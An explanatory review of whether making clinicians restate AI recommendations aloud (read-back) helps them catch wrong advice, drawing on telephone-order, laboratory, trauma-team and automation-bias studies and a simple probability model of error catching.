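# Reading back AI recommendations: does saying them aloud help people catch errors?

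## What a read-back is and why people propose it for AI advice

A read-back is the practice of repeating a message before acting on it, so that someone can check that it was received correctly. Pilots read back clearances from air traffic controllers, and nurses read back orders that doctors give over the telephone. A newer proposal would require people who receive a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system to restate and acknowledge its parts before accepting it. The aim is to keep people from accepting recommendations automatically.

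Suppose a hospital doctor is treating a patient whose urinary infection has spread to the blood. A decision-support program recommends the antibiotic gentamicin, 400 mg once a day, and lists the infection and the patient's normal kidney function as its reasons. Kidney function is important here because the kidneys clear gentamicin from the body and the drug can damage them. With an ordinary interface, the doctor clicks "accept". Under the read-back proposal, the button stays locked until the doctor has said the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the reasons aloud.

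Now suppose the program used the kidney result from last week's blood test, but this morning's result, which the doctor saw on the ward round, was much worse. Supporters of read-backs hope that having to say "normal kidney function" will remind the doctor of the new result. But the doctor may say every word correctly while thinking about the next patient, and the wrong dose then goes ahead even though the record shows a read-back.

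### The terms

Strictly, a *read-back* is the receiver's repetition or restatement of a message before acting on it. In the *hearback*, the sender or another listener compares the read-back with the original message and corrects any difference. If a nurse repeats a telephone order as "fifty milligrams" and the doctor answers "no, fifteen", the nurse has given the read-back and the doctor has done the hearback. *Closed-loop communication* is the whole exchange of message, read-back, and confirmation or correction. When the sender is a computer program, a designer has to decide who checks the read-back.

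A *component* is a part of a recommendation that can be checked separately. The gentamicin recommendation has at least four (patient, drug, dose, and reason), and the doctor could be right about three and wrong about the fourth.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a recommendation without checking it, as when a doctor clears twenty alerts in a minute by clicking the same button. Much of it comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, defines automation bias similarly and adds that people also overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag.

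*Overreliance* is easier to count because it means accepting wrong AI advice, as when the doctor orders the 400 mg. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, which can also hurt patients and may be more common in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants in both groups rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer more often than they switched to follow incorrect advice. A procedure that only made people more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors but also lead people to reject good advice.

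*Cognitive forcing* is a step built into a task to make a person think before accepting an answer, such as asking a doctor to write down a dose before the program displays its own. A read-back of AI advice is meant to work the same way. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor goes beyond *compliance*, which is performing the required step, to *engagement*, which is thinking about the content while performing it. A doctor who recites four components from the screen has complied, and one who stops at the words about the kidneys is also engaged. Compliance is much easier for a computer to log than engagement, a problem hospitals met long before anyone proposed read-backs for AI.

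### From radio to the hospital

Closed-loop communication grew out of early two-way radio procedure, particularly in the armed forces and aviation, where speakers could not see each other's faces. Medicine borrowed it later. In *Learning from aviation safety*, Stahel (2008), a surgeon, called pilots' read-backs a hallmark of aviation safety and found the practice "virtually nonexistent among surgeons". He cited an American College of Surgeons study of closed legal claims, in which 85% of the harmful events traced to a communication breakdown involved speech and only 4% involved writing. Legal claims are an unusual sample, and surgical teams may talk more than they write, so the figures are better evidence that spoken messages fail than that read-backs would have prevented the failures.

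Stahel wanted surgeons to follow an existing rule. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, included read-back in its National Patient Safety Goals for 2004. The 2009 wording, which Stahel quotes, covered verbal and telephone orders, as well as critical test results (those that call for immediate action) reported by telephone. The person receiving the information had to write it down and then read back the complete order or result.

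Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes how Baystate Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, put this into practice. Whoever took the call gave a name or ID number, then read the test, value, units and patient's name back to the laboratory technician. The technician typed a comment into the laboratory report recording the read-back. Staff measured compliance by manually reviewing reports of critical results, and they were looking into software that would hold back any result without the comment. Such software would ensure that every result had a comment, but it could not show whether the technician had listened or the nurse had thought about the number.

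Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission's hospital standards required staff to use a "record and 'read back' process" before acting on a verbal order or a verbal report of a critical test result. Its *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) lists that element as deleted from 1 January 2026 and notes that more direct requirements replace it or that it has moved into guidance. None of the three verbal-order requirements for 2026 in its training webinar, *Accreditation 360* (2025), mentions read-back. The goal on critical results in its *National Performance Goals* (2025) covers who reports a result, to whom and how quickly.

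The Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* still has inspectors check whether a hospital's policy requires read-back for every verbal order. In section *A 0454* of its guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, also says it expects policies on verbal orders to include "a read-back and verification process". CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list that section among those revised. The deletion of the free-standing rule is weak evidence about whether read-back works, since the Joint Commission presented the rewrite as a way to streamline its manual and bring it closer to the federal conditions.

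All of these rules cover messages between people, where the main worry is that the receiver will mishear. A doctor seldom misreads a recommendation on a screen, so the purpose of reading back AI advice would be to catch advice that is wrong even when the doctor has read it correctly.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Training alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference material and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations.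 For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which version. They assessed the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

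The 84.9% is the score of physicians who had sound AI advice, not of physicians working without AI. Both groups had AI advice, and the second group's was partly flawed, so the trial doesn't show whether that group would have done better with none. The 73.3% also understates the damage, because it averages in three cases where the advice was fine. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did overall, and the cases were about equally hard, it would have scored roughly 62% on the three cases with flawed advice, a loss of about 23 points.

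This may not be automation bias, because inaccurate information might mislead people just as much whoever supplies it. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, but an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues came closer to that comparison. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that people wrote all of the advice in that experiment and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

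Some evidence, however, suggests that trust in the machine plays a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. But every suggestion in that comparison carried the AI label, and people who favour AI might also differ in other ways, such as being more willing to take advice in general.

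Even if the objection is right, doctors still need a remedy, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether the doctor trusted a machine too much or simply believed bad information. But the objection does affect which remedy to choose. If wrong information misleads people whatever its source, teaching doctors to distrust AI in particular will not help much, and comparing each component of a recommendation with the evidence is more likely to help. The annotation experiment gives a small reason for optimism, because its participants also corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. A required read-back makes accepting a recommendation take more effort, which might lead people to correct more errors, provided that rejecting it is no harder.

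Surgeons have been similarly ready to accept wrong suggestions. Morais, Godbole and colleagues asked 19 surgeons to judge 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays suggesting where to cut. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. They could therefore tell good overlays from bad ones to some extent, but not well. Because the overlays were mock-ups and the images did not move, the 60.6% does not predict how often surgeons would accept wrong overlays in a live operation, where they can shift the camera and look again.

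Accepting AI advice also doesn't prove that the advice changed anyone's mind. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 readings in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction. Their final diagnosis matched the prediction in 93 readings, but in 81 of those their unaided diagnosis had already been wrong. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became a wrong one. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses can have been correct, so the wrong predictions overturned at least three in ten of the correct ones. A read-back would probably have done little in the 81 cases, because the pathologist had no better answer to recall.

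Estimates from other experiments range widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, puts the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as the clearest experimental estimate. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These studies count different things under different conditions, so no single figure can be treated as *the* rate of automation bias. In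 all of them, though, wrong advice led some people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, and a read-back might help those people.

Anyone designing a read-back procedure needs to know whether making people restate an AI recommendation leads them to reject more of the wrong ones without also rejecting many more of the right ones, and what form the restating has to take. Few, if any, trials have directly tested spoken read-back of AI output, so most of the evidence comes from air traffic control, clinical teams, patient handoffs, and experiments with other ways of making people think before they accept AI advice.

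## Which errors a read-back can catch

A doctor gave a spoken order for 5 mg of gentamicin for a premature baby awaiting transfer to a children's hospital, and the nurse heard 500 mg. The pharmacy was closed, so a supervisor fetched seven adult-strength vials from a night cabinet. One nurse drew up the drug and another injected it. Nobody noticed the error until the ambulance crew arrived and asked what the baby had received. The baby's kidneys kept working normally.

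The case appears in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006). It is a *transmission error*, in which the message is right but the receiver mishears, misreads or misses part of it. Read-back works well for this kind of error because the sender knows the intended message and can correct a wrong repetition.

Koczmara, Jelincic and Perri (2006) point out in *Communication of medication orders by telephone* that only the person who gives a telephone order can check it against what they intended. They also describe a case in which this check failed. An anaesthesiologist ordered a fentanyl drip of "50 to 100" micrograms an hour, and the nurse heard "5,200". The nurse read the order back several times, but the anaesthesiologist never objected, presumably because "fifty-two hundred" sounds like "fifty to a hundred". A pharmacist questioned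 the dose and telephoned the anaesthesiologist. Reading out single digits ("five, two, zero, zero") would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

The Pennsylvania article also describes a doctor who ordered Zosyn, a penicillin-type antibiotic, for a patient with a documented penicillin allergy. The nurse heard the order correctly, but neither realised that the patient should not have the drug. The patient received two doses, without ill effect, before the pharmacy flagged the error the next day. This is a *content error*, meaning that the message itself was wrong. If the nurse had read the order back, the doctor would have confirmed it.

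Wrong AI advice is nearly always a content error. When the doctor with the outdated kidney result says "400 mg, normal kidney function", software that compares those words with the recommendation will find a perfect match. Transmission errors can still happen, as when a doctor skims a screen and misreads "once a day" as "twice a day", and read-back should catch those fairly well.

The balance is different in hospitals. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of 11,540 errors, attributes 32.3% to staff misreading an order or not reading it, and 12.9% to incorrect or inappropriate prescriptions. But an audit can count only the errors that someone found, and a wrong prescription that everybody followed is easy to overlook. Even so, a procedure that works well on this mix of errors could do much less for AI advice.

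People sometimes catch content errors. *Human factors in resuscitation* describes a simulated emergency with a child in which 9 of 125 drug orders had the wrong dose, and staff caught five of the nine before giving the drug.

### How restating could expose wrong advice

Most simply, a read-back may make the doctor look at a component they would otherwise have skipped, but this only works if the component is there. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* mentions an incomplete spoken order for blood, after which a young woman with type O-negative blood received O-positive. Nobody can repeat a blood type that the order leaves out. AI output has the same problem. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Reading back what is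 on the screen won't reveal a missing allergy warning, but a fixed list of things the doctor must state might.

Restating a component could also prompt the doctor to compare it with what they already know, provided they have relevant knowledge or can easily check the evidence. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted notes recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the false entries. A person who knows the case can recognise this kind of mistake on sight, but one error is too few to give a rate, and the physicians were not reading anything back.

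Reading advice aloud lets a colleague hear it, which can help if the colleague is within earshot, knows something useful and is willing to say it. In *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a medical student leading a simulated resuscitation asked how often the team could give adrenaline. One nursing student suggested every three to five minutes, and another said that it was still too soon for the next dose. The team was using an exchange meant for confirming instructions to discuss whether they were right. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends having a second person listen to spoken orders where possible, and stating what each drug is for. The purpose gives the listener something to check, since "Zosyn" alone sounds fine to anyone who doesn't know about the allergy.

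Finally, the read-back adds a few seconds, which help only if the doctor uses them to think again or glance at the chart rather than just wait for the button to unlock. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, lists delays among the cognitive forcing steps that encourage reflection, but adds that such steps do not locate the failure in the AI system.

### A simple model

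Leaving the colleague aside for a moment, the doctor has to do three things to stop a wrong recommendation. They must attend to the faulty component, notice that it conflicts with something, and act on what they noticed. This gives a simple model:

P(error caught) = P(component attended to) × P(conflict noticed, given attention) × P(person acts, given notice)

Call the three factors attention, noticing and action. Suppose a hospital's program makes 50 wrong recommendations. All the numbers in the table are invented.

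| Attention | Noticing | Action | Errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.8 |

In the top row, doctors attend to the faulty component in 30 of the 50 cases, notice the conflict in 15 and act in 12. A read-back that raised the attention rate to 0.95 would increase the number of errors caught from 12 to 19. The bottom two rows describe doctors who have little means of checking what they read, and for them the same improvement in attention yields only 1.4 extra catches. Even if these doctors always attended to the faulty component and always acted on the conflicts they noticed, they would catch only 5 of the 50 errors, because their noticing rate is 0.1.

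A hospital could also get about the same benefit without a read-back. If it raised noticing from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance by showing the latest kidney result beside the dose, doctors would catch 19.2 errors with attention still at 0.6.

The starting figure of 12 in 50, or 24%, is not far from what one experiment found. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately, which leaves 25% to 35% who dealt with them properly. The totals don't show whether the others skimmed past the errors, read them without seeing anything wrong, or saw a problem and let it go.

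Researchers have drawn up similar lists of what human oversight of AI requires. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and the right intentions. Neither list is an experimental result, but both make it clear that effective oversight takes more than getting someone to look.

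People can notice an error and still fail to act on it. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians secretly working with the researchers made deliberate errors during simulations, and lower-ranking staff mostly challenged them indirectly. An AI program has no rank, but the consultant who wants to follow its advice does. Experts working alone can also notice an AI error and leave it uncorrected.

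### Whether the reader can check the advice

Noticing is the factor that a read-back improves least. Many studies examine what does improve it, and most of them concern explanations, meaning whatever a program displays to justify its answer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If a program outputs only that a route to the exit exists, the reader has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the program also draws the route, the reader can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than solving the maze.

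Most explanations don't help people verify the answer. A program may list the facts that most influenced its recommendation, but the list doesn't show that the recommendation is right. A bad recommendation can have a credible reason. In the gentamicin case, "normal kidney function" is a good reason to give the full dose, but the test result is out of date. A doctor can check this if the screen shows the date of the test and links to the latest result, but not if it shows only that kidney function counted heavily in the calculation.

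Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation made the answer verifiable, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the teams also did so without the explanations. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, so the pattern may look clearer than it really is.

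They also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They conjecture that a drawn route to the recommended exit would no longer be enough to check the answer, because the reader would also need to see the routes to the other two. The same difficulty arises with drugs. A doctor can check fairly quickly whether a gentamicin dose suits the patient's kidneys, but whether gentamicin is the *best* antibiotic depends on the alternatives, which a read-back of the recommendation doesn't mention.

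Even when people can check, they may decide it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice, often unconscious, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the true exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

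Highlighting the AI's route had no detectable effect on overreliance in the easy and medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, which took the most work to solve unaided. People given the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more work to follow, accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In one version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The group was small and the color made errors obvious, so this result mainly shows that people reject advice once they know it is wrong.

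On this account, a read-back reduces the extra time needed to check a recommendation only if it does some of the checking. Suppose a proper check takes 60 seconds and a read-back takes 10. Without the read-back, the doctor can accept the recommendation at once or spend 60 seconds checking it. With the read-back, accepting takes 10 seconds and checking takes 70, so checking still adds a minute. It would add less if the doctor had to read out this morning's kidney result along with the dose, because the read-back would then include part of the check.

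Mazes are very different from medicine, and both papers are from 2023. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) still cites the finding that people overrely less when verification is more worthwhile. Later experiments have mostly supported the distinction between evidence that people can check and explanations that only sound good. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People overrelied less when the AI cited sources or when its wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

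People don't always read the sources, however. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants in an earlier question-answering study opened them only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 crowdworkers assessed AI verdicts on factual claims and could open the evidence in the same window. Participants consistently relied on the evidence, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. This suggests putting the evidence beside the words the doctor has to read back, and being cautious about adding a fluent written justification.

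In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge AI answers to maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped. In larger tests that used AI models in place of human raters, mistakes by more accurate models tended to be harder to detect. Rewording the justifications didn't make mistakes easier to detect, but adding information from outside them did. So as AI gets more accurate, doctors may have fewer errors to catch but be less likely to catch each one.

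*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring noticing separately. The researchers gave 162 people AI-extracted facts about science articles, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could check the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had apparently not used the material provided, so inattention explains less of the result than it would in ordinary use.

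The table gives the *catch rate* (the share of wrong answers people rejected) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of right answers they rejected). Both are estimates calculated from the published averages. With 30% of answers wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6 times the catch rate, minus 0.3.

| Material for checking | Seconds per answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
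| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% |

People given the AI's explanation worked fastest and missed more than half the errors. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers. The researchers had also prompted the AI to justify each answer, so a doctor given a more balanced explanation might do better.

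### Where the model is too simple

The three-factor model leaves out how readily people object, which shows up in the false-alarm column. People who saw the passages rejected more wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. A catch rate combines how well people can tell right advice from wrong with how much evidence they want before they object, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate the two. In the results from Irons and colleagues, the standard measure of the ability to tell right from wrong is roughly 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the AI explanation. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that the explanation mostly made people readier to accept answers and had little effect on their ability to judge them. The experiment therefore supports Fok and Weld less strongly than the catch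 rates alone would suggest.

A read-back could instead make doctors reject more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Suppose the 50 wrong recommendations are among 500. A doctor who rejected 38% of all recommendations at random would, on average, catch 19 of the wrong ones, the same number as in the successful read-back above, but would also reject 171 of the 450 right ones.

The factors also affect each other. Multiplying them is still valid, because nobody can notice a conflict in a component they ignored or act on a conflict they missed, but it is a mistake to change one factor and assume that the others stay the same. Raising attention from 0.6 to 0.95 adds 17.5 cases to the 30 that doctors already looked at, and doctors look at these extra cases only because the procedure makes them. If they notice the conflict in a fifth of the extra cases instead of half, the read-back adds 2.8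 catches instead of 7.

Speaking might also use up attention that the doctor needs for comparing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention and found that they skip independent checks more often under mental load. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that people may accept AI output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. If reciting four components reduced the probability of noticing an error from 0.5 to 0.3 in every case, doctors would catch 11.4 errors, compared with the 12 they caught without a read-back. The read-back would break even at a probability of about 0.32. Saying words aloud can also help people remember them, so speaking could either raise or lower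 the probability of noticing an error.

The model also covers only one person. If a colleague who overheard the read-back independently caught a fifth of the wrong recommendations, the two of them would stop about 25 of the 50 instead of 19. But two people looking at the same screen probably don't catch errors independently, and if neither has seen this morning's kidney result, the colleague won't help catch an error that depends on it.

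## What read-back achieves for test results, orders and emergencies

When a blood test gives a dangerously abnormal result, the laboratory telephones the ward, and the person who answers may mishear the number or write down the wrong one. There is fairly direct evidence that read-back catches these mistakes. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested it at three healthcare organisations by requiring anyone who took such a call to repeat the message. The read-backs exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), and the laboratories corrected all of them.

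Asking for the read-back and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds. Over 822 calls, that is just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which is worthwhile if even a few of the 29 errors would have led to the wrong treatment. Physicians had the highest error rate. They made mistakes in 6 of 95 calls (6.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 5%), compared with 23 of 727 calls (3.2%) for everyone else. With only six errors among the physicians, the difference could be due to chance.

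The laboratory heard each mistake as it happened, which was enough to show that people mishear results. The researchers would have needed a comparison group to show how many of the mistakes would have reached a patient, since a doctor might have looked up the written result anyway. The 3.5% could also be too low, because the speaker and the listener can both miss an error, as the anaesthesiologist and nurse did when "50 to 100" became "5,200".

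All 29 were transmission errors. If a technician had mixed up two patients' samples, the call would have counted as error-free.

The time read-back takes per error caught also depends on how often people get the message wrong. If a doctor misread one on-screen AI recommendation in 200, read-backs at 12.8 seconds each would take about 43 minutes for every misreading they caught, instead of six minutes.

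A read-back is also of little use if the laboratory can't reach anyone who can act on the result. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues found that the appropriate provider failed to read a critical value back within five minutes in 49.5% of 301 cases. The hospital then told callers to try the physician who had most recently written in the patient's record instead of the admitting physician, and the failure rate fell to 31.3% of 201 cases. The rate of failure to read back within 30 minutes did not change significantly. The physician who wrote the latest note is presumably also the one most likely to know about recent results, such as that morning's kidney test, which is a reason to have that physician read back an AI recommendation.

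### Remembering what was said

Repeating a message might also help the person repeating it to absorb it. Researchers looked for this effect in 88 simulated emergencies. At the start of each one, they gave recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants some facts about the patient. When the emergency developed, the staff called an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. From video recordings, the researchers noted each time somebody told the anaesthetist one of the facts, and whether the anaesthetist read it back, gave some other spoken answer or said nothing.

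Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know facts they had read back as facts they had not answered (p < 0.001). They were 3.16 times as likely to know facts they had answered in some other way as those they had not answered (p = 0.03).

These are probably odds ratios. If 8.27 were a ratio of probabilities, the anaesthetists could have known at most 12% of the facts they hadn't answered, because no probability can exceed 100%. That is possible, but it seems low for information a colleague had just told them. The odds of knowing a fact are the probability of knowing it divided by the probability of not knowing it, and an odds ratio makes a change look larger than a ratio of probabilities does. Harris and colleagues, for example, report an odds ratio of 0.46 for read-back failure, which means the odds fell by more than half, although the failure rate fell by a little over a third.

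The table shows what the two figures would mean as odds ratios. The first column is invented, and the other two follow from it.

| Knew the fact after no answer | After another spoken answer | After a read-back |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 40% | 68% | 85% |
| 60% | 83% | 93% |

In every row, much of the improvement comes from giving any answer at all. The reported p-values come from comparing each kind of answer with silence, so they don't show whether the extra gain from read-back is more than chance.

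A more basic problem is that the anaesthetists chose what to read back. Someone who already thinks a potassium level is important is more likely to repeat it and to remember it, and might have remembered it just as well without saying it aloud. Similarly, an anaesthetist who is busy with the patient's airway may neither read back a fact nor remember it, because their attention is elsewhere. To find out whether reading back itself improves memory, researchers would have to choose at random which facts the anaesthetist reads back.

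Even if the whole effect is real, read-back would help people remember an AI's errors as well as its correct advice. In the gentamicin case, it would help the doctor remember the phrase "normal kidney function", which is the part that is wrong.

### Speed and errors in emergencies

Most studies of closed-loop communication in emergencies observe teams that talk as they normally would. In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017) timed 387 spoken orders in video recordings of 89 trauma cases at a children's trauma centre. On average, the team took 3.85 minutes to complete an order. At any given moment, the team was about 3.6 times as likely to complete an outstanding order if it was closed-loop (hazard ratio 3.6, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3). The paper describes this as "3.6 times sooner", which would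 be equivalent only if that likelihood stayed constant over time.

It isn't clear that the read-back made the difference. An order counted as closed-loop only if the leader directed it at a particular person, that person repeated it and the leader acknowledged the repetition. Leaders directed 126 orders at a particular person, and 101 of those became closed loops, so at most 25 of the 286 other orders were directed at anyone in particular. The comparison is therefore largely between orders given to a particular person and orders called out to the room. Other research on emergency teams has found that people are more likely to act on direct commands than on indirect ones.

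Injury severity might matter too. An analysis of 55 trauma activations found that teams completed more closed loops when patients were more severely injured, and people may also work faster on those patients. But El-Shafy and colleagues found no significant difference in completion times between higher and lower levels of trauma alert, so severity is less of a worry than the missing names. They also measured speed without checking whether the orders were right, so a wrong dose given sooner would have counted as an improvement.

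Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how the team will talk. In one experiment, 13 people each led two simulated newborn resuscitations. The two assisting nurses used standardised communication techniques in one simulation and ordinary speech in the other. The researchers counted departures from the recommended resuscitation steps as errors, so the errors included wrong decisions as well as misheard messages, unlike those in the laboratory study. The leaders tended to make fewer errors when the nurses used the standardised techniques. They also started ventilation 1.7 seconds sooner and chest compressions 7.9 seconds sooner. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 13 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

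Diaz and Dawson (2020), in *Impact of Simulation-Based Closed-Loop Communication Training on Medical Errors*, found a much larger change among real patients. Staff in a children's emergency department practised closed-loop communication in two simulations a month apart. The researchers then reviewed the charts of patients in the most urgent category for the four months before the training and the four months after. They found 19 errors in nine patients before and five errors in nine patients after, a rate ratio of 3.8 (99% confidence interval 1.4 to 10.2).

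That result depends on very few patients. Errors often cluster in the same case, so one or two cases could account for much of the difference. The number of patients with at least one error fell from eight to five, which could easily be chance. The study had no control group, and the simulations gave staff practice in handling emergencies as well as in talking to each other.

*Reducing preventable adverse events in obstetrics by improving interprofessional communication skills* reports significantly fewer preventable adverse events, including fewer diagnostic errors, after a communication training programme in maternity care. Wrong AI advice is much more like a diagnostic error than a misheard dose. But the programme also taught structured handovers and used role-play to address hierarchy, and either could have made staff more willing to question a diagnosis. The paper describes the effects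 of closed-loop communication in earlier research as small to medium, and notes that researchers had mostly evaluated it as part of broader teamwork training.

### How often teams do it

Read-back is nearly universal in some laboratories but inconsistent at the bedside. *Critical insights*, a study of a haematology laboratory, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back. Practice varies a lot between countries. In *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, only 9 of the 38 that telephoned critical results had a read-back policy.

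In emergencies, the rate depends heavily on what researchers count. For *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, an observer stood within five feet of the trauma leader in an adult emergency department and recorded 186 orders. An order counted as closed-loop if somebody audibly repeated it, a much looser test than El-Shafy and colleagues used. In a third study, described on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, researchers watched 60 emergency teams that included 120 anaesthesia staff.

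| Setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telephoned critical results | Call included a read-back | 96% |
| Adult trauma, medication orders | Somebody repeated the order | 73.5% |
| Adult trauma, blood orders | Somebody repeated the order | 61.9% |
| Emergency teams with anaesthesia staff | Call-out led to a closed loop | 45% |
| Children's trauma | Leader directed the order at someone, who repeated it, and the leader acknowledged the repetition | 26.1% |

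The adult trauma figures are less encouraging than they look, because many read-backs came too late to prevent a mistake. The observer noted the timing for 60 of the read-backs, and 34 of them came after the patient had already received the drug or blood. Those 34 were still useful because they let the leader know the job was done. If the 60 were typical, only about three in ten of all orders had a read-back in time to stop an error. The locked "accept" button in the AI proposal would at least fix the timing.

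Only 23 of the 163 medication orders included the drug, the dose and the route. Staff read back 111 orders, so at least 88 of those were incomplete. Teams can evidently read back orders regularly without insisting that they be complete. The missing part was usually the route, which leaders may have left out because everyone assumed that the drug would go into a vein. But 42% of the orders lacked the drug's name or the dose. Of the 100 orders for which the observer recorded whether a unit was given, 96 had none.

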